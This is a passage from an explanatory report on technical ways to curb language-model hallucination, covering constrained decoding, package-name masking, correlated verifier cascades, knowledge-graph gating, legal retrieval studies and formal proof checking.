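### Is abstention training just more data?

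Abstention training adds examples, but it also changes the kind of examples the model sees and what it is rewarded for. It uses far less data than pretraining, which may use trillions of tokens. A few hundred questions substantially changed Qwen3-14B's behaviour, but they could not have taught it many of the facts it lacked.

The right training example also depends on what the model has already learned, so developers have to test the model and grade its answers. Scaling training data alone does not include that testing and grading.

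The working definition keeps the training objective fixed, so errors that would persist with more pretraining text can count as structural even if abstention training removes them. If developers later pretrain the model on more text, they may need to test it again, because it may now be able to answer some of the questions they trained it to decline.

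## What can constrained decoding prevent?

Constrained decoding can make particular statements impossible, whereas abstention training only makes false statements less likely. At each step of generation, a program blocks every token that would break a given formal rule, such as the grammar of JSON or a list of permitted names. The model's parameters and training data stay the same. Constrained decoding can remove some errors completely, but only those that can be distinguished from correct output by a formal rule.

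### The masking algorithm

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives an early description of the usual method, which repeats five steps:

1. A parser, a program that checks text against the grammar, reads the output so far and works out its position in the grammar.
2. The parser marks every token that could still lead to a valid string.
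3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which researchers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to step 1. The end marker becomes available only when the string is complete.

If y is the output so far and p(t | y) is the model's probability for the next token t, the new probability is

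q(t | y) = p(t | y) / Z(y) for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

where Z(y) is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a company wants records in JSON, such as {"name": "Ada Moreno", "born": "1987-06-14"}. Constrained decoding allows the model to start only with an opening brace, so it cannot begin with "Sure, here is the record". After the quotation mark that opens the date, only digits can follow. The model's probabilities might then change as follows.

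| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| 19 | 0.24 | yes | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.06 | yes | 0.20 |

After the last digit of the date, the grammar allows only the closing quotation mark, then the closing brace, then the end marker. Every finished record is therefore valid JSON with a date in the right format. A loose grammar would accept the 45th day of month 19, but a stricter one can limit the output to real calendar dates. No date grammar can verify that the model wrote Moreno's actual birth date.

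The guarantee holds only if generation finishes. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where CodeLlama 34B tried to use a function that did not exist. The constraint steered it to a valid one, but the model then kept adding function calls to the same line and never completed the program. An output length limit can also cut off a JSON record before its closing brace.

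Masking can be nearly as fast as unconstrained generation after some preparation for each grammar, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026). The software needs the model's token probabilities. Companies that offer models over the internet often hide these from users, but they can apply the mask themselves.

### Schemas that force an answer

In the example above, the model would probably have written "unknown", but the company's schema, which specifies a record's fields and what each may contain, did not allow it. Masking therefore turned a likely abstention into an invented date. If Moreno's birthday appears in no public text, more training data of the same kind will not help, because the schema still forces the model to guess.

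In the finished record, a date that the model predicted with high confidence looks the same as one it made up. The software can still get a clue from Z(y), which was only 0.30 here because the mask removed 70% of the model's probability. A developer could record these values and check the records where they are low.

A better solution is to allow null, JSON's empty value, which is written without quotation marks. The model must then choose between null and a date before it writes the first quotation mark. If it writes a quotation mark to begin "unknown", it can no longer produce null and has to produce a date. The schema should therefore also permit the word "unknown", or the prompt should tell the model to use null. Even then, the model may guess for the same reasons that models guess in ordinary text.

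### From syntax to types

Grammars can describe more than JSON, including the syntax of programming languages. But syntax accounts for few of the errors in code that models write. Mündler and colleagues studied TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which variables have types, such as number or string. A compiler checks the types before the program runs. In their tests, 6% of the compiler errors came from syntax and 94% from failed type checks.

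In one of the paper's examples, a model has written "parseInt(num", where num is a number but parseInt requires a string. Closing the bracket here would be syntactically valid but cause a type error. The paper's software tracks the type of every variable and searches for operations that turn a number into a string. It finds ".toString()", so it allows that continuation and blocks the closing bracket.

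Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from scratch, type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.8%.

The share of programs that also solved the task rose much less, by a relative 3.5% on average. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it went from 79.6% to 81.8%. A program can satisfy every type rule and still compute the wrong result. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the function sometimes ended without returning a result. The constraint forced the model to add another statement, and it correctly added "return 1", but "return 7" would also have satisfied the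 type rules.

The experiment may slightly overstate the method's benefit. The software covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and regenerated only the failures with constraints. Some of the gain may come from this second attempt.

### Lists of permitted names

A stricter constraint allows only names from a closed list. The best-studied case is software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models often recommend packages that do not exist.

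In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, the share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious code, which runs on the computer of anyone who installs the recommended package.

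In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages did not exist. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The newer models had larger training sets, but two of the five are small versions and the developers changed much else, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

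All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up 5% of the distinct false names but 42% of all false mentions. Churilov suggests that this happens because tutorials refer to packages by informal names and because models extend naming conventions too far. If he is right, more text of the same kind might repeat the misleading cues rather than correct them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real conversations, found that newer models mostly invent one-off names, so the overlap may depend on the prompts.

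*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used masking to stop models from inventing package names. The software stays inactive until the model writes the installation command "pip install". It then allows only continuations that lead to one of the 706,618 names in a copy of the PyPI list. On five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the share of invented packages from 3.25–8.39% to zero, but responses took 7–28% longer.

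The rate is zero because the software prevents the model from writing any other name in that position. Other methods leave some errors. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that always choosing the most likely token reduced the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 19.3%. In earlier research, fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented packages reduced its rate from 16.14% to 2.66% but also lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, as expected, since it acts only on installation commands. It therefore does not stop a model from inventing a name elsewhere, such as in a file that lists a project's packages.

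A list of real names also does not ensure that the model chooses the right one. Models sometimes recommend "google-protobuf" for the Protocol Buffers data format, but the package is called "protobuf" on PyPI. Once a model under PackMonitor has written "google-", it cannot go back and must complete the name of an existing package that starts that way, which will do something else. The researchers counted names that did not exist, but not existing packages that were wrong for the task.

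A name's presence in a registry doesn't make it safe. Of the 2,282 false names that Churilov collected, 25 had become real packages about six months later, and at least one carried malware. If a developer automatically copies the list of permitted names from the registry, the list will include the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues had made the same objection to looking names up in the registry. A company can use its own list of approved packages instead, but this will block useful packages that nobody has reviewed.

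Closed lists can also cover the functions in a code library, the people in a database or the links in a knowledge graph. A decoder limited to paths in the graph cannot invent a link from Aristotle to Galileo. But when someone asks who taught Aristotle, it could still follow a real link to the wrong person, such as his pupil Alexander the Great. This masking acts while the model writes, whereas the system in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) checks each claim against a graph after the model writes it.

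How much a list of allowed answers helps depends on how many wrong answers it excludes. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a model limited to a list of all calendar dates can still give any wrong date. Limiting the list to that person's birthday would make an error impossible, but then the database has supplied the answer and the model has only copied it.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

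The "google-protobuf" example illustrates a general problem with masking, which checks whether a token can lead to a valid string but not how likely the model is to produce one from there.

Suppose the model gives the first token "google" a probability of 0.9 and "protobuf" 0.1. After "google", it would complete a real name only 1% of the time, while "protobuf" is already a complete name. Masking leaves both probabilities unchanged because both tokens can lead to a valid name, so the model still picks "google" 90% of the time.

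Now suppose we let the model write freely and discard every answer that is not on the list. The model produces a valid answer starting with "google" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "protobuf" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Of the answers we keep, about 8% (0.009/0.109) start with "google". This is the model's probability of starting with "google", given that its answer is on the list.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula for this ideal:

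p(t | y, valid ending) = p(t | y) × h(yt) / h(y)

where h(y) is the probability that the unconstrained model would produce a valid string after writing y, and yt is y followed by the token t. In the example, h is 0.01 after "google" and 0.109 at the start. Masking in effect sets h to 1 for every allowed token. Calculating h exactly would usually mean adding up the probabilities of far too many continuations.

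Park, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a simple task in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half of the time, and from there it could write only 00000.

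Masking can distort a model's output probabilities almost completely. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared masking with the ideal distribution for Qwen3-8B on grammars of matching brackets. The total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, reached 0.996.

But masking does little harm when the model would usually follow the rule anyway. Let ε be the probability that the unconstrained model breaks the rule. Masking and the ideal method both give every valid string at least its original probability, because both divide that probability by a number no greater than 1. The valid strings had a total probability of 1 − ε, so the two resulting distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, and the distance between them is at most ε. If 99% of a model's unconstrained records are valid JSON, the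 probability of any result under masking is within one percentage point of its ideal value.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

The simplest way to avoid the distortion is to generate answers without constraints until one is valid. In the package example, this would take about nine attempts on average. With a strict grammar and a long output, it could take millions.

Park and colleagues call the task of matching the ideal probabilities "grammar-aligned decoding", and they propose a method that learns from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking but records how much probability the mask removed along each path. After it generates 00000 once, it picks 0 as the first character much less often, because the record shows that a first 0 almost never leads to a valid string. They prove that the method eventually reaches the ideal probabilities.

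However, it can be slow, and on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Its effects on correctness were mixed. On one programming problem, 1,588 of the 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where it converged slowly, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under masking.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and train a small model to predict from the parser's state whether an output will be valid. This prediction replaces h. One version came closer to the ideal than masking did on 12 of 14 test grammars, at about the same speed. On a full grammar for database queries, Park and colleagues' method took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample, while the new method took a few seconds.

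*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) allows some distortion to reduce computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write well under it.

All of these methods except *GrammarRL*, which rewards good outputs, try to preserve the relative probabilities the model gives to valid outputs. This does not correct factual errors. If Moreno was born in March but the model gives June a higher probability, decoding that is perfectly aligned with the grammar will still favor June.

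### Effects on reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether format constraints make models reason worse, but constraints can do so if they leave no room for intermediate steps. For example, a schema with a single field for a whole number, applied from the first token, would stop DeepSeek-R1 from spelling out "DEEPSEEK" before counting its Ds.

This harm comes from the schema more than from masking, since prompting for only a number would have the same effect. Developers can avoid it by adding a text field for the model's reasoning or by applying the mask only to the final answer. The reasoning has to come before the answer because the model cannot use steps it has not yet written.

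Mündler and colleagues' coding tests give no sign of a general loss of ability, since the share of correct programs rose for all six models on both sets of problems. But these models had to write programs anyway, so the constraint did not force them to reason in an unfamiliar format. In Park and colleagues' test with strings of zeros and ones, a constraint did stop a model from doing something it could otherwise do easily. The prompt had not mentioned the grammar, so nothing led the model to favour a first digit that allowed more valid continuations. Describing the required format in the prompt should reduce this kind of damage, because it makes valid output more likely before any masking.

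### Are format errors structural?

Enough training text would probably eliminate malformed records in common formats, although these mistakes are not hallucinations. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, each model made 636 attempts at HumanEval problems. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 wrote 11 programs with syntax errors, the 9-billion version wrote 4, and the 27-billion version wrote 2. Qwen2.5 32B wrote none. Boudourides's 30 usable thesaurus records also support this, since he reports no masking, but a model that failed 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of producing 30 usable records in a row.

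Type errors were more common, but they also became rarer in larger models. Including syntax errors, 103 programs from the smallest Gemma model failed to compile, compared with 15 from the largest. Mündler and colleagues also cite tests of harder problems, in which leading models of early 2025 wrote code that failed to compile 18–39% of the time in Rust and 40–60% of the time in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data. This suggests that more text in those languages would reduce the errors, in which case they are not structural. However, none of these comparisons varied only the amount of data, and the models are now old.

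Package names are harder to learn than syntax because a list of hundreds of thousands of names follows no compact set of rules. The list also changes after training. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. A model cannot learn about a removal from more text written before it, but a developer can update a list of permitted names at any time. PackMonitor takes about 4.4 seconds to process a new list of 700,000 names.

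## What can external verification prevent?

External verification checks a draft against something outside the model, such as a database, a document or a proof checker, and withholds the draft if the check fails. It can catch false sentences that masking permits, since masking can enforce a format or a list of names but not truth. How many errors verification prevents depends on how often the checker accepts false drafts, and on whether it misses the kinds of mistakes that the model makes.

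### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are false, and a checker catches 95% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 5 of the 100 false ones and 855 of the 900 true ones get through. The system releases 860 answers, of which about 0.6% are false. It withholds the other 140, or 14% of all drafts, and nearly a third of those were true.

In general, the false share of released answers is

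pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of drafts that are false, a is the share of false drafts that the checker accepts, and b is the share of true drafts that it accepts. In this example, a matters far more than b. If the checker never rejected a true draft, the false share would still be about 0.6%, so wrongly rejecting true drafts mainly costs the user answers.

A second checker of the same quality would reduce the false share to about 0.03% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. But suppose 30 of the 100 false drafts contain a mistake that every checker shares with the model, such as a common misconception, and always accepts. The checkers still catch 95% of the other 70.

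| Checks in a row | False share, independent mistakes | False share, 30 shared mistakes | Drafts withheld, 30 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 3.7% | 20% |
| 10 | practically zero | 5.3% | 43% |

With shared mistakes, the second check barely helps and the third makes things worse, because each check removes another 5% of the remaining true answers but none of the shared mistakes.

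*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general theory of this effect. Suppose a checker accepts 30% of false drafts on average. If every false draft has a 30% chance of passing each check, 9% survive two independent checks. If 30% of false drafts always pass and the rest never do, 30% survive any number of checks. Real checkers probably fall between these extremes, and the drafts that survive early checks tend to be more likely to survive later ones. In Han's main example, half of the drafts are correct, the checker never rejects a correct one, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same false draft is 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the released answers are correct, while a calculation that assumes independence gives 99.8%. These figures come from a mathematical model, so they do not show how strongly real checkers' mistakes are correlated.

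### How often do models share mistakes?

A model checking its own work is the most obvious case of shared mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In the example above, a checker with this acceptance rate would lower the false share only from 10% to 7.3%, even if it never rejected a true answer.

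All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general images.

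A different model is usually a better checker than the model that wrote the answer. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical image questions, measured how well a checker's scores separate hallucinations from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models reached 0.726 when checking their own answers, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.821 when checking the other models' answers. Part of this gap exists because GPT-5.4 was the best checker in the study, but every model, including GPT-5.4, was worst at checking its own answers.

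Different models still make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because their developers train them on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

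Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one of these models is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

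The effective number of independent judges in a group of n is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models are worth 1.4. But more independence doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number to 3.8, yet their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

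Better models may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models' errors are easy to spot because their solutions often contain contradictions, while strong models build coherent solutions on an early mistake. A checker that uses separate evidence, such as a birth register, avoids much of this problem because its errors have little to do with what the model learned from text.

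### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov built a checker of this kind in November 2025 and called it the Licensing Oracle. It relies on a knowledge graph made up of triples such as "Colorado River – flows through – Utah". The system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves the part of the graph that is relevant to the question.
2. A language model drafts an answer using those facts.
3. Another program extracts the draft's factual claims and turns them into triples.
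4. The oracle checks that each triple is in the graph and obeys rules, for example that a river's source is higher than its mouth.
5. If every claim passes, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

They tested the oracle and several alternatives on questions about rivers in the United States.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
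| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved passages | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The oracle answered 89.1% of questions correctly, no better than ordinary retrieval's 89.5%, but it abstained on the rest instead of giving false answers that the graph did not support. The retrieval system could not abstain, so most of its remaining 10.5% were presumably wrong answers. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, the oracle scored 89.0%, again with no false answers.

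The zero hallucination rate follows almost automatically from the design, because the system releases only claims it finds in the graph, and the same graph is used to judge whether claims are correct. A mistake in the graph would therefore pass as a fact. This is a concern because a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. The oracle also rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules, although the published algorithm should reject all of them.

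The evaluation assumed that the system extracts claims perfectly. If the Licensing Oracle's extractor misses a claim in the draft, that claim goes unchecked. According to the published algorithm, an answer from which the program extracts no claims goes straight to the user. Miya (2025), in *Eidoku*, describes a different checker, which tests whether a statement fits its context, and argues that extraction failures mostly make such a checker reject too much. That may be true when a program misses a fact in the reference text rather than a claim in the draft.

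The comparisons with other methods are weak too. Each condition ran once, the number of questions varied, and the retrieval test used more questions than the 17,726 in the dataset. The model fine-tuned on the facts scored 8.5% on what appear to be its training questions. This looks more like a failed training run than evidence that fine-tuning cannot work.

The guarantee is also limited to what the graph contains. The oracle cannot confirm a true claim that the graph lacks or combine several triples to support a conclusion. It also cannot handle facts that change over time or ambiguous questions, such as one that doesn't specify which Colorado River the user means. The experiments support the conclusion that a strict gate can block false claims where a correct and fairly complete database exists. They do not support the broader conclusion that Ackermann and Emanuilov draw from them in a later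 paper, that only external validation with abstention can eliminate hallucinations.

### Retrieval supplies evidence without enforcing it

Retrieval-augmented generation is much more common than a strict gate. A search program finds documents relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An obscure fact no longer has to be stored in the model's weights, and developers can update the documents without retraining the model. On the river questions, retrieval raised Gemini's accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) similarly found that supplying the text of the law reduced invented or misquoted legal sources for every model tested.

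But nothing in this process forces the answer to agree with the documents. The search may find the wrong ones, and the model may misread the right ones or add claims of its own. Models also tend to repeat falsehoods planted in the prompt, so an inaccurate document can cause an error the model would not otherwise have made.

Some of the best evidence on how often retrieval fails comes from legal research tools. In early 2024, some vendors were advertising "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported a claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

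Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States*. It also said a court had recognised users' rights to content they had made in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Checking that the cited case exists would have missed both mistakes.

Newer studies use different questions and scoring, so they cannot show exactly how much the tools have improved. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, based on answers from July 2025, tested three specialised legal products and ChatGPT with web search. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, all higher than lawyers working without generative AI. The study did not report a separate hallucination rate or include the large vendors whose tools Magesh and colleagues tested.

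Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four language models and asked the eight resulting systems 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system overall, GPT-5 with keyword search, made such claims in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. With the other search method, GPT-5's rates rose to 36.2% and 22.0%, so the quality of the search mattered a great deal.

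An unsupported claim may still be true. The rate of claims that the evidence contradicted ranged from 5.3% to 27.9%. However, this rate was sometimes higher than the general one, which should be impossible if it counts a subset of the same errors. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, it was 16.6%, twice the general rate. The exact figures are therefore doubtful. The models were also fairly old when the study appeared in August 2026.

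Unsupported claims were a particular problem on questions with a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR does not require this. On false-premise questions written by a legal expert, the share of answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 6.5% to 54.8%. Retrieval is less useful here because a search for a nonexistent rule may return similar rules, and the model has to detect that none of them matches the question.

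*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026, but it does not report whether those firms used retrieval.

A developer can add a filter that compares each sentence with the passage it cites and removes the sentence if the passage does not support it. The filter usually needs another language model to make this judgment, so its usefulness again depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

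### When is automatic detection possible?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program could learn from examples to detect hallucinations. They adapted Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an adversary reveals true statements from one of a set of candidate languages. The detector can check whether any statement belongs to a candidate language and whether the language model can produce it. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model can produce false statements.

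A detector can provably succeed using only true examples if and only if a learner could identify the true language from the same examples. Such identification is often impossible. One direction of the proof is simple, because a detector with access to the true language can check the model's possible outputs against it one at a time and will eventually find any false one.

Conversely, a learner with a working detector can find the true language by going through a list of candidates. It runs the detector on each candidate as if that language were a model's output. The detector flags every candidate that contains a false statement, and true examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true one. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the true language.

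The earlier example, in which the true language is either all whole numbers or all those from some lowest one up, shows why true examples may not be enough to detect hallucinations. A model that can output any whole number hallucinates unless the true language includes all of them. However many negative numbers the detector has been given, the language might stop at the lowest of them. A detector that always reports hallucinations for this reason will be wrong if the language is all whole numbers, while one that eventually reports none can be wrong if the language does stop there.

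Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each candidate language contains all the multiples of some number. They wrongly say that detection is impossible in this case. The highest common factor of the numbers seen so far will eventually equal the right number, which identifies the language. The theorem does not depend on this example.

Labelled false examples make detection possible for every countable list. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, it only has to check whether the model can produce any of those labelled false. It will eventually find a falsehood if the model can produce one, and will never flag a model that can't. Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with expert feedback.

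This guarantee sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs, and it assumes that all of them are correct. The detector also judges the model as a whole, so it can't tell a user whether a particular answer is false. A model that could produce even one false statement in a trillion answers counts as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples are necessary, what happens when some labels are wrong, and whether a detector could test if hallucinations exceed some chosen level.

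Labels help when errors have something in common. Terven and colleagues trained a judge on 8,000 graded answers, and it spotted errors on new questions better than the model's own check did. But a detector can't learn an unrelated stranger's birthday from other people's labelled birthdays, however many it has, so it needs a record of the date.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics allows a much stronger check because a proof contains everything needed to confirm it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

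An AI reviewer gives weaker assurance than Lean's kernel. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes research in economic theory in which one AI system proposes results and another tries to refute them. If the reviewer finds no flaw, the result may still be wrong, because both systems may have accepted the same faulty lemma. Lean's kernel was not trained on text, so it does not share a language model's misconceptions. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects any false step, however convincing the step looks. A true statement may also fail the check if its proof has a gap, and the system can then withhold it.

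One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The original version had 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person about 47 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks described in their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports that computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

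Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to check that themselves. According to the hypothesis, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. If the formal statement covered only inputs with a real part greater than 1, Lean would accept a short, valid proof because the function has no zeros there, but the actual hypothesis would remain unproved. A reader therefore has to check the final statement, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms, but not the millions of lines in between.

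The same method works for software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct, for example, took 20 person-years. For one of the libraries, written for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could try only some of those inputs. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, or show that the results are correct.

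A specification, the formal statement of what a program should do, can also leave out something its author took for granted. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A model could suggest the missing condition, but a person has to decide whether the final specification describes the program they wanted.

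When a user asks a question in ordinary language, a chatbot must translate it into a formal statement before using a proof checker. If a model does the translation and gets it wrong, the checker may approve a valid proof of the wrong claim. The user, who sees only an answer in English and a note that a computer has verified it, may have no way to notice the error.
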